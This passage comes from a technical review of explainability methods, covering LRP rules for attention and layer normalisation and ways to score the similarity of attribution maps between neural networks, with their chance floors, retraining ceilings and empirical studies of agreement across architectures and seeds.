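where $d$ is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of $Z$ into positive weights that sum to 1. Each token's output is a weighted average of the values. Both factors in the product $AV$ depend on the input, and propagation rules built for fixed weights go wrong when that happens. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$, with a zero baseline, the output changes by 1. DeepLIFT, computed with the modified derivative, gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2.

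There are two common remedies. CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is $3 + 2 = 5$. If its relevance is also 5, CP-LRP gives the values 3 and 2. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and 1 and sends the other 2.5 to the attention weights, and from there through the softmax to the queries and keys. The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint already contained a rule for products that gives half to each factor when the baseline is zero.

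For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation around the current values. If $R_{A_{ji}}$ is the relevance of the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, the corresponding entry of $Z$ receives

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big).$$

The second operation is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a token has two activations, 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. Doubling both activations also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the normalised values unchanged. Whenever scaling the input has no effect on the output, the gradient × input scores must sum to zero, even if the output is not zero. In this example both gradients are zero, so both scores are zero too. The usual fix, also from Ali and colleagues,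 is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. The first normalised value is then $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which correctly sum to 1.

With these changes, LRP is still backpropagation with some of its rules replaced. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which past measurements drive a forecast. It writes the map as $x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, the input times a gradient computed with altered rules at the nonlinearities, attention and normalisation. Because this is not the true gradient, the equality between ε-LRP and gradient × input in ReLU networks doesn't carry over to transformers.

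Researchers have not settled on the right alterations. You et al. tested both remedies on BERT, a language model, using two collections of film reviews, and compared the scores with the effect of deleting each feature in turn. CP-LRP matched those effects better than AttnLRP, mainly because holding the attention weights constant helped in the middle and late layers. In early layers, splitting the relevance could work better. AttnLRP does better on other tests, which insert or delete the highest-scoring features in order. You et al. also prove that the equal split depends on grouping, so in a product of three factors the shares change with which two the network multiplies first.

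Other work looks for relevance that the rules lose. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions ignore positional encodings, and that a complete map should assign relevance to positions as well as tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks, not to the ordinary layers between them. The paper passes relevance through those layers' activation functions unchanged, as the original ε-LRP does.

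Such gaps arise partly because programmers have had to write rules for each architecture by hand. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies rules to the elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients. Its system, DynamicLRP, works backwards through that record. When an operation lacks information it needs, the system records the calculation as a "promise" and completes it later. Using the same elementary rules for two transformers of different design removes separately written LRP code as one reason for their maps to differ.

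## Turning two sets of maps into one similarity score

Any of these methods, run on 1,000 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, produces about 150 million scores per network. Comparing two networks means reducing two such collections to one number, which requires choosing a target output, a set of probe images, a common size for the maps and a similarity formula, and deciding whether to keep the scores' signs. Each choice can change which networks look related.

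Three published recipes all use cosine similarity, which treats each map as one long list of numbers:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cosine is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. Multiplying a whole map by 100 doesn't change the cosine, so it doesn't depend on how strongly a network responds overall.

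In their 2019 recipe, Song and colleagues average the maps of all the units in a hidden layer, giving one map $A_k$ per probe image for network A and one map $B_k$ for network B. Their distance between the networks over $N$ images is

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos(A_k, B_k)}.$$

The same group's follow-up, Song, Chen and colleagues, in *DEPARA*, replaces the average with a single target output, the Euclidean length (norm) of the layer's activations $F(x)$. The map is gradient × input,

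$$v_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial \lVert F(x)\rVert_2}{\partial x_i},$$

and the score is the mean cosine over the probe images, plus a second term discussed below.

Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compare saliency maps one class at a time. As Klabunde and colleagues write it in their survey, the score for networks $f$ and $g$ with $C$ classes is

$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \cos\big(|\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_i)|,\; |\nabla_{x_i} g_c(x_i)|\big).$$

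### The target output

The class-by-class recipe compares one network's map for "horse" with the other's map for "horse", so it only works if both networks have the same classes. Hidden units have no such labels, and unit 7 of one network has no counterpart in another, so the other two recipes combine the units before comparing the networks.

Averaging each network's maps before comparing them can hide a difference between the networks. Suppose network A has one output that depends only on the left half of the image and another that depends only on the right half, and network B has the same two outputs in the opposite order. If these are hidden units, the swap is only a renumbering, and the averaged maps should be identical. If they are the scores for "horse" and "car", the networks use opposite halves of the image for each class, but averaging first still gives a cosine of 1, while comparing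 class by class gives 0.

The class-by-class score has its own drawbacks. On ImageNet it takes 1,000 backward passes per image, one for each class. It also weights all classes equally, so on a photograph of a goldfish the "goldfish" score makes up only a thousandth of the result. An auditor who cares about a network's decisions would do better to compare the maps for the predicted class.

The norm in *DEPARA* also combines the units, but with unequal weights. By the chain rule,

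$$\frac{\partial \lVert F\rVert_2}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{F_k}{\lVert F\rVert_2}\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

If two units have activations of 3 and 4, the norm is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. A unit whose activation is near zero adds almost nothing to the map, however steep its gradient, whereas in a plain average it would count as much as any other unit.

The norm has the advantage that rotating a layer's activations doesn't change it. Suppose we rotate a layer's activations $F_1$ and $F_2$ by 45° and the next layer rotates them back, so the network's function is unchanged. The new activations are $(F_1 - F_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(F_1 + F_2)/\sqrt2$, which add up to $\sqrt2\,F_1$, so an averaged gradient × input map now omits $F_2$. The norm's map stays the same, although it can still change under the stretching that Braun and colleagues' invertible matrices also allow.

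The choice of layer can reverse a comparison. In one *DEPARA* experiment, the team trained a network on photographs of twelve kinds of object and compared it with two possible starting points, a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on synthetic pictures of the same twelve kinds. With maps from each candidate's first layer, the synthetic-picture network was closer to the photograph network, with a mean cosine of 0.60 against 0.45 for the ImageNet network. With maps from the last layer, the ImageNet network was closer, at 0.52 against 0.45.

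### The probe images

Song and colleagues built three probe sets: 1,000 images from five buildings in the Taskonomy data, 1,005 indoor scenes from 67 categories, and 1,000 varied photographs from the COCO collection. All three sets produced similar relationships between tasks. Song and colleagues also varied the number of images from 100 to 2,000 and saw almost no change, so they consider a few hundred sufficient.

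If the cosine varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean has a standard error of 0.01 for 100 images and 0.003 for 1,000. More images reduce this random error but not a bias that affects every image, such as a method's tendency to give high cosines for any two networks.

A mean can also hide a rare but important difference. If one probe image in a hundred carries a copyright tag, and the cosine between two classifiers' maps is 0.1 on those images and 0.9 on the rest, the mean is still 0.892. Anyone looking for shortcuts like the horse classifier's should inspect the images with the lowest cosines and check that the probe set contains the suspected shortcut.

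Another problem is that features tend to occur together. A photograph that shows a dog's ears usually shows its fur too. Jones and colleagues found that such correlations make networks look considerably more similar than they are. To correct for this, they use image inversion. They start with a photograph of a different class and alter it until the network's hidden activations nearly match those for the target photograph. The altered photograph should then contain the features that this network uses, without the ones that merely accompany them.

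*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared the predictions of networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. The more resistant the networks were, the less they agreed on ordinary photographs and the more they agreed on inverted images. Although the study did not compare maps, a map score depends on the probe images in the same way. Each inverted image is also generated using one network of the pair, so each pair has two scores, one for each network's images.

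This problem should affect comparisons of attribution maps less than comparisons of hidden activations, because a map with high enough resolution can separate the ears from the fur.

### A common size

The networks that Song and colleagues collected take images ranging from 128 × 128 to 512 × 680 pixels. The team therefore resized each probe image to fit the network, computed the map, and resized the map back to the probe image's original size.

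When a signed map is shrunk by averaging, positive and negative scores can cancel out. If four neighbouring pixels have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, their average is 0, and the region looks irrelevant. Taking absolute values before shrinking gives an average of 1.5. A paper that reports "absolute maps at 128 × 128" should therefore state whether it took absolute values before or after shrinking.

Shrinking the maps also makes the score less sensitive to small displacements. If network A's map highlights a single pixel and network B's highlights the one next to it, their cosine similarity is 0, but it becomes 1 if shrinking merges the two pixels. This makes the score better for checking whether both networks use the horse but worse for checking whether both use its outline.

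Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, suggest how large such effects might be. They compared attribution methods on one image classifier. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, both scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Because the two pairs differ in method as well as resolution, the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from resolution alone.

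### Signs

The networks $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ rely on the same inputs but compute different functions. Their gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The cosine similarity of these signed maps is 0, which correctly reflects the difference in function. Taking absolute values first raises the similarity to 1, which correctly reflects the shared reliance.

Signs are informative for class scores, where a positive score is evidence for the class, but they can be arbitrary for hidden units. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but flips the sign of the unit's map. This changes the average of the signed maps over the layer but not the map of the norm.

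For saliency, the formula of Song and colleagues takes the absolute value for each unit before averaging, which their single backward pass cannot do. They cite Ancona and colleagues for this single-pass computation in TensorFlow. *DeepExplain*, Ancona and colleagues' attribution library, takes one target per call, and TensorFlow's gradient function sums the gradients of every number in that target. Passing it an entire layer would therefore sum the units' gradients before taking the absolute value. Readers cannot tell from the paper alone which version produced its saliency results, and the two versions give very different scores for unrelated networks.

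### Unrelated networks do not score zero

Absolute maps contain no negative numbers, so the terms of $\sum_i a_i b_i$ cannot cancel. Two such maps have a substantial cosine even if they are unrelated.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose every gradient in both networks is an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average absolute value of such a draw is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Over $n$ pixels, with $n$ large:

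1. The numerator of the cosine is close to $n \times \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \times \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} = n\sigma^2 \cdot 2/\pi$.
2. Each map's squared length is close to $n\sigma^2$, so the denominator is also close to $n\sigma^2$.
3. The cosine is therefore close to $2/\pi$, or 0.64.

Averaging over hidden units makes this worse. If each map is the average of $D$ independent absolute gradients, its mean stays at $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ but its variance shrinks to $\sigma^2(1 - 2/\pi)/D$. The maps become flatter, and two flat maps look alike:

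$$\cos \approx \frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi + (1 - 2/\pi)/D}.$$

| Absolute gradients averaged, $D$ | Expected cosine of unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.9994 |

Shrinking an absolute map has the same effect as averaging over units. Merging each block of 2 × 2 pixels averages four absolute gradients, which raises the expected cosine from 0.64 to 0.88.

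Unrelated networks score about 0.64 if the saliency code sums the gradients first, which makes $D$ effectively 1, but they could score above 0.99 if the code follows the published formula. But real gradients are not independent. Units in one network share the layers below them, so averaging 1,000 units smooths a map far less than the table suggests. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated, and real maps often have a few very high scores, which lowers the cosine of unrelated maps. If two unrelated maps have no negative scores and each has a standard deviation $v$ times its mean, their cosine is about $1/(1 + v^2)$, which is 0.2 at $v = 2$.

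A simple partial fix is to subtract each map's mean before computing the cosine. This gives the Pearson correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated maps of this kind, but it does not remove similarity that comes from the photograph itself.

### A distance that can turn negative

The formula for $d$ is one divided by the mean cosine:

| Mean cosine | $d$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
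| 0.01 | 100 |
| −0.01 | −100 |

Ranking networks by $d$ gives the same order as ranking them by mean cosine when all the cosines are positive, but not when a mean cosine is negative. For example, a pair with a mean cosine of −0.01 has a distance of −100, so a program that selects the smallest distance will rank it ahead of a network compared with itself, whose distance is 1.

The mean cosine can't be negative with saliency, which has no negative scores. It can be with gradient × input and ε-LRP, the methods for which Song and colleagues report better results. For independent Gaussian maps with signs, the mean cosine over 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels would be within about 0.0001 of zero. The absolute value of $d$ would then typically exceed 10,000, and $d$ would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The published rankings may not have involved any negative means, since related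 vision networks tend to have positive cosines. A safer distance is $1 - \cos$, which is 0 for identical maps, 1 for unrelated signed maps and 2 for opposite ones.

The score $d$ is symmetric, but transfer can work well from A to B and badly from B to A. Song and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little because they use only rankings. Rankings can differ by direction, since B may be A's nearest neighbour while B's nearest neighbour is C.

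The full score in *DEPARA* also includes a form of representation similarity analysis (RSA), which does not use attribution. For each network, the method computes the cosine between the hidden activations of every pair of probe images and ranks the pairs by this cosine. It then multiplies the correlation between the two networks' rankings by a weight λ and adds the result to the mean cosine of the maps.

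In the layer experiment, the RSA term ranged from 0.01 to 0.81 across the layers of the ImageNet network, while the mean cosine of the maps stayed between 0.45 and 0.55. The team set the weight λ to 1 when a tenth of the new task's training images were available and to 10 when only a hundredth were. With either weight, the total mostly follows the RSA term, so a high total is weak evidence that the two networks' maps agree.

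### Scores that use ranks, signs or local patterns

The cosine gives the most weight to the highest scores. For example, if two maps both have a score of 10 at one pixel, and each has a score of 1 at 50 other pixels where the other map has 0, their cosine is $100/150$, or 0.67, although they have only one highlighted pixel in common.

Krishna and colleagues define six alternatives, based on interviews with 25 data scientists. They designed the formulas to compare two methods on one model, but the same formulas can compare two models using one method. Four of the six use only the top $k$ features, those with the largest absolute scores. The last column of the table gives the expected value when seven features have random order and signs in both maps and $k = 5$.

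| Score | What it measures | What it ignores | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-$k$ overlap) | Share of the top $k$ that both maps have | Order, sign, size | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both have, with the same sign | Order, size | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both have, at the same rank | Sign, size, near misses | 0.14 |
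| Signed rank agreement | Same rank and same sign | Size, near misses | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | Size, how far apart the features are | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | How closely the two rankings match overall | Size | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ on a dataset with seven features. With those numbers, the lowest possible overlap is 0.6 and chance would produce about 0.71, so a score of 0.71 is not evidence of agreement. With 1,000 pixels out of 50,000, chance overlap is only 0.02. Even so, the team considers top-$k$ scores meaningless for single pixels and applies them to patches.

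In one interview study, 24 of 25 data scientists said that importance values from different methods are not comparable, which is a reason to use ranks. That reason is weaker when the same method produces both maps. Ranks also have a drawback, because most pixels in a photograph have scores near zero and their order is largely noise. If two maps agree perfectly on the top 5% of pixels and order the rest at random, their Spearman correlation is only 0.14. The choice between ranking signed and absolute scores also matters, because strong evidence against a class comes last when ranked by signed score and near the top when ranked by absolute score.

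Kendall's τ is another rank correlation. It counts the pairs of features that the two maps put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. In the 5% example it is 0.10. Neely, Schouten and colleagues used it in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) to compare attribution methods on text, where the features are words or pieces of words. They got similar results with the Spearman and Pearson correlations, so for short texts the choice of coefficient may matter little. Such a text has at most a few hundred features, and far fewer irrelevant ones than a photograph.

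Structural similarity comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the scores inside it:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Structural similarity ignores long-range patterns, and unlike the cosine, it changes when one map is multiplied by a constant, so both maps need the same scale. Shared blank areas also raise the score, because a window in which both maps are zero has a similarity of exactly 1. Two maps that are blank over the same 90% of the windows therefore score about 0.9 even if the remaining windows have nothing in common.

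### Finding the floor and the ceiling

The Gaussian floor of 0.64 is only an illustration, so anyone using a similarity score should measure the floor for their own networks and images. Two ways of doing this take little compute, and they capture different things.

One check is to compare the trained networks with untrained ones of the same design, on the same photographs. This reveals similarity that comes from the photographs and the architecture rather than from training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. A digit on a black background is an extreme case. If black pixels have a value of zero, gradient × input can highlight only the digit, whether or not the network is trained.

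The other floor comes from mismatching the images, comparing network A's map of one photograph with network B's map of another. It includes similarity from anything the two networks do on every image, such as favouring the centre, and from the positive cosine that absolute maps have by construction. It leaves out similarity due to the edges in a shared photograph, so it is likely to be too low for judging whether training made two networks alike. The higher of the two floors is therefore the safer choice. If networks trained for clearly unrelated tasks are available, they provide a more direct floor than either.

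The ceiling comes from training the same design on the same data several times from different random starts and comparing the resulting networks. It will usually be below 1, and how far below varies a great deal with the method and the networks. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, traces part of the noise in gradient maps to the random start and reduces it by averaging over an ensemble. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* reports that a second network can learn to identify which network produced a given map.

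If the two networks have different designs, each needs its own ceiling. Suppose maps from retrained copies of A have a mean cosine of 0.9 with one another, and maps from retrained copies of B have a mean cosine of only 0.4. If each signed map is a stable pattern plus independent noise, the highest cosine one could expect between A's maps and B's is about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$, which they would reach if their stable patterns were identical.

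With a floor and a ceiling, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$r = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}},$$

which is 0 for unrelated networks and 1 for networks that are as similar as retrained copies. A raw score of 0.80 with a floor of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.90 becomes 0.62. With a floor of 0.75, the same raw score becomes 0.33.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes similar corrections for comparing predictions. Cohen's kappa rescales the observed agreement $p_o$ using the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

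$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two classifiers that each call 90% of patients healthy would agree on 82% of patients by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44. Kappa scores chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, even when the classifiers' error rates make perfect agreement impossible. Min-max-normalised disagreement uses those error rates to calculate the lowest and highest possible disagreement. Classifiers with error rates of 10% and 15% must disagree on at least 5% of inputs and can disagree on at most 25%, so an observed disagreement of 11% becomes $(11 - 5)/(25 - 5) = 0.3$.

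Those limits follow from arithmetic, so no pair of classifiers can break them. The floor and ceiling of a map score, however, are measured with some error, and rescaling magnifies errors when the two are close together. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 0.97, an error of 0.005 in the raw score shifts the rescaled score by 0.25. Averaging absolute gradients over a large layer can bring the floor and ceiling this close together, and rescaling then cannot produce a reliable comparison.

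A rescaled score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. An exact copy of a network has a raw score of 1, which becomes 1.38 with a floor of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.90. A score well above 1 can help detect a stolen model, because networks trained independently on the same data would be expected to score only about 1.

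## How much maps differ between networks trained for the same task

Published measurements imply ceilings from below 0.3 to 0.99 for networks that learned the same task about equally well. The ceiling depends on the attribution method, the score and how the networks differ. The networks may be different kinds of model, have different architectures, or differ only in the random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

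### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Thackshanaramana used 24 datasets, all tables in which each row is a case (such as a loan applicant or a patient) and each column is a feature, and trained five models on each. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was a linear model, logistic regression. Average accuracy was 79% for the linear model and about 82% for the tree-based models. The comparison used only the test rows on which all five models predicted the same label, which were about 68% of the test rows.

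The SHAP scores of two tree-based models had a mean rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets, and it remained when other linear models replaced logistic regression. The linear models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another and 0.39 to 0.47 with the tree-based models.

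At least part of this gap reflects a real difference in what the models do. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, its weight times its distance from the average, whatever the other features are. A tree-based model can learn interactions between features. Suppose its output is $x_1 x_2$, where each feature is equally often 1 and −1. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5. At $(1, -1)$ the output is −1 and each gets −0.5. The score for $x_1 = 1$ changes sign when $x_2$ does, which can't happen in a linear model.

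Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that, if the data contain an interaction, the gap persists however much data one collects. The proof argues that two tree-based models end up with the same SHAP scores because they come to predict the same label almost everywhere. This reasoning is flawed, because it would also rule out a gap between a tree and a linear model whose labels match almost everywhere. The measured gap is possible because the models agreed only on the selected rows, and could still disagree elsewhere or reach the same label with different confidence.

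A second experiment compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. Their correlation was exactly 1, against 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression, and Thackshanaramana concludes that random variation in training explains none of the gap. But by default, XGBoost uses every row and column to build each tree, so the different seeds probably produced identical models.

Small neural networks gave a very different result:

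| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.51 | 46.9% |

A neural network's scores were hardly closer to another neural network's than to a tree's. Thackshanaramana attributes this to random variation in training and acknowledges that the result does not fully fit the claim that the kind of model drives disagreement.

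The disagreements involve important features. In 77% of all comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. Among defendants rated high-risk by both models in the COMPAS reoffending data, XGBoost's main feature was prior convictions and logistic regression's was age.

The gap may be partly due to SHAP. On five of the datasets, the gap between kinds of model was 0.08 with LIME instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana also computed the SHAP scores with one algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression. The logistic regression algorithm had little random error, but the two algorithms can treat correlated columns differently, which would look like a difference between the models.

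These correlations should not be treated as an upper limit for image networks, because a column such as "age" means the same thing in every row of a table, while a given pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Thackshanaramana also ran the comparison on handwritten digits, where 32% of comparisons fell below 0.5, but describes that result as preliminary.

### Six architectures judging whether an image looks real

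Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six pretrained image networks of different designs: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. They used each network to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images that 25 people had rated. They froze the networks' weights and trained a small "head" on top of each one to turn its features into a rating. They trained ten heads per network, with different random starts and data splits. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, and disagreement among the raters limits any model to about 0.82.

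Pixel masking, one of the three attribution methods, covers a square around each pixel with zeros, at three sizes from 3 to 65 pixels wide, and records how far the predicted rating falls. It uses no backward pass, so errors in propagating scores back through the layers cannot explain its results. On average, the masking maps of different architectures had correlations near zero, except for those of VGG-16 and VGG-19, which had a correlation of 0.35.

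The two VGG networks have almost the same design, and both seem to have learned only image quality, which correlated closely with authenticity in people's ratings (0.84). Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality explains, the correlation between those ratings and the VGG predictions fell to 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The similar maps could therefore come from the similar design or from a shared reliance on signs of quality, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

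The near-zero correlations are also hard to interpret because the team did not check whether two heads on the same network produce similar masking maps. Masking took about two hours per image for all 60 heads, so the team used only one head per architecture. If two heads on the same network produce dissimilar maps, a near-zero correlation between architectures is little evidence that the architectures differ.

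Grad-CAM and LIME were fast enough to use for this comparison. For heads on the same network, the mean correlation of Grad-CAM maps was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME maps, the mean correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Agreement between architectures was much weaker. It was moderate at best for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME.

These ceilings are too high for networks trained from scratch. With frozen weights, all ten heads share the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines, and only the weighting can change. Maps can also correlate highly but differ in their most important regions. For Barlow Twins, the Grad-CAM correlation was 0.99, but only 77% of the pixels in the top 5% of either map were in the top 5% of both. For DenseNet161, this overlap was 41%.

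### The same architecture, trained again

Woerl retrained entire networks. The main experiment used 30 copies of ResNet18, a fairly small image network, trained from different random starts on ten ImageNet classes. The copies were almost equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, Woerl computed the gradient map of every copy, the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and defined the signal-to-noise ratio

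$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

Across three image collections, the average ratio of what the copies had in common to how much they varied was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the variation was about twice as large.

This ratio can be converted into a ceiling for the cosine. If each copy's map is $\mu$ plus an independent deviation, the expected product of two copies' maps is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, because the deviations cancel on average, and each map has a squared length of about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Therefore

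$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}.$$

For ratios of 0.44 and 0.59, this gives cosines of 0.16 and 0.26. Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.2 when their signed gradients are compared pixel by pixel, so a value of 0.2 is not a sign that the networks do unrelated work.

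Taking absolute values of the gradients makes related maps harder to distinguish from unrelated ones in the idealised Gaussian case. Unrelated saliency maps then have a cosine of 0.64, and maps whose signed gradients have a correlation of 0.26 have a cosine of only 0.66. The gap may be larger for real saliency maps, since two networks can have steep gradients in the same places but with opposite signs.

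The architecture affects the ceiling too. Woerl found that gradients were noisier in deeper networks and cleaner in wider ones. The ratio for an image was unrelated to how well the networks classified it.

Giving networks the same starting weights makes their maps only slightly more similar. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 0.69 for networks with different starting weights and 0.83 for networks with identical ones, which corresponds to a rise in the expected cosine from 0.33 to 0.41. The remaining variation came from other random choices in training, such as which images go into each batch.

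*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) concludes that random initialization has little to do with what the gradients look like after training. This conclusion and Woerl's results can both be true, although they appear to conflict. The 2021 paper tests whether the poor quality of ordinary networks' gradients is left over from their random starting weights. Woerl's results concern differences between trained networks that started from different weights, which can arise even if each network has lost every trace of its starting weights.

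Gradients are an extreme case, but Woerl also found qualitatively different maps with DeepLIFT, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was less affected when computed at the last convolutional layer. Methods that treat the network as a black box are also affected, because retraining changes the function the network computes.

In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Matthew Watson and colleagues had already found that SHAP and integrated gradients attributions varied a great deal between networks with identical architectures and different seeds. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on chest X-ray networks. Most gave less repeatable results across retrained networks than networks trained specifically to locate the disease did.

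There is less evidence about language models. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Zafar and colleagues in which attributions varied widely between text classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Thackshanaramana calls large language models the most important case still to test. Until someone tests them, anyone comparing two language models' maps has to retrain a model to find the ceiling, and retraining a large model is rarely affordable.

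### Training for robustness

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Networks trained this way have more similar maps.

*Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers trained with two ordinary optimisers and with two kinds of adversarial training. It used rank correlation to compare the networks' maps from six attribution methods, averaging over thousands of images. The maps of the two adversarially trained networks were more strongly correlated than those of the two ordinary ones. Maps of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network were only weakly correlated. Adversarially trained networks with different architectures also had strongly correlated maps.

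A likely reason is that adversarial training removes attribution from the background. Santos and colleagues outlined the objects in 1,200 images by hand and found that, for five of the six methods, adversarial training raised the attribution of the object relative to its surroundings. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* contains a cleaner test, using images made of a block with a digit and a block with a meaningless square. The gradients highlighted the digit in robust networks, but not reliably in ordinary ones. If two networks' maps are both nearly blank outside the object, the maps will correlate highly even if the networks use different parts of the object. Santos and colleagues also note that Moayeri and colleagues reported the opposite effect: adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to the background.

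*If you've trained one you've trained them all* found the same trend in 2022 by comparing networks' hidden activations. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, its first author, Haydn Jones, reports a mean similarity of 0.67 on ordinary photographs across nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. Similarity was much lower on inverted images, which contain mainly the features that one of the networks uses. It rose as the networks became more robust, and Jones and colleagues suggested that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

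The 2025 re-examination by Klabunde and colleagues supports only part of this. It used CKA and three other measures, and found that robust networks trained on the full ImageNet had more similar representations. But for networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, only one of the four measures rose significantly with robustness on ordinary images. On inverted images, similarity rose for all three datasets.

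The study also traced much of the disagreement between the predictions of robust networks with similar representations to their final layers. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each network and trained the new one on the same data, the predictions agreed more. They did not compare maps, but the result suggests that robust networks' maps will look more alike for a hidden layer than for a class score, so a ceiling measured for one may not hold for the other.

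The method used to make networks robust also affects which changes to an image they ignore. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 with three methods of adversarial training that were about equally effective. Networks trained with different methods largely did not ignore the same changes, scoring around 0.5 on this measure, compared with about 0.93 for two networks trained with the same method.

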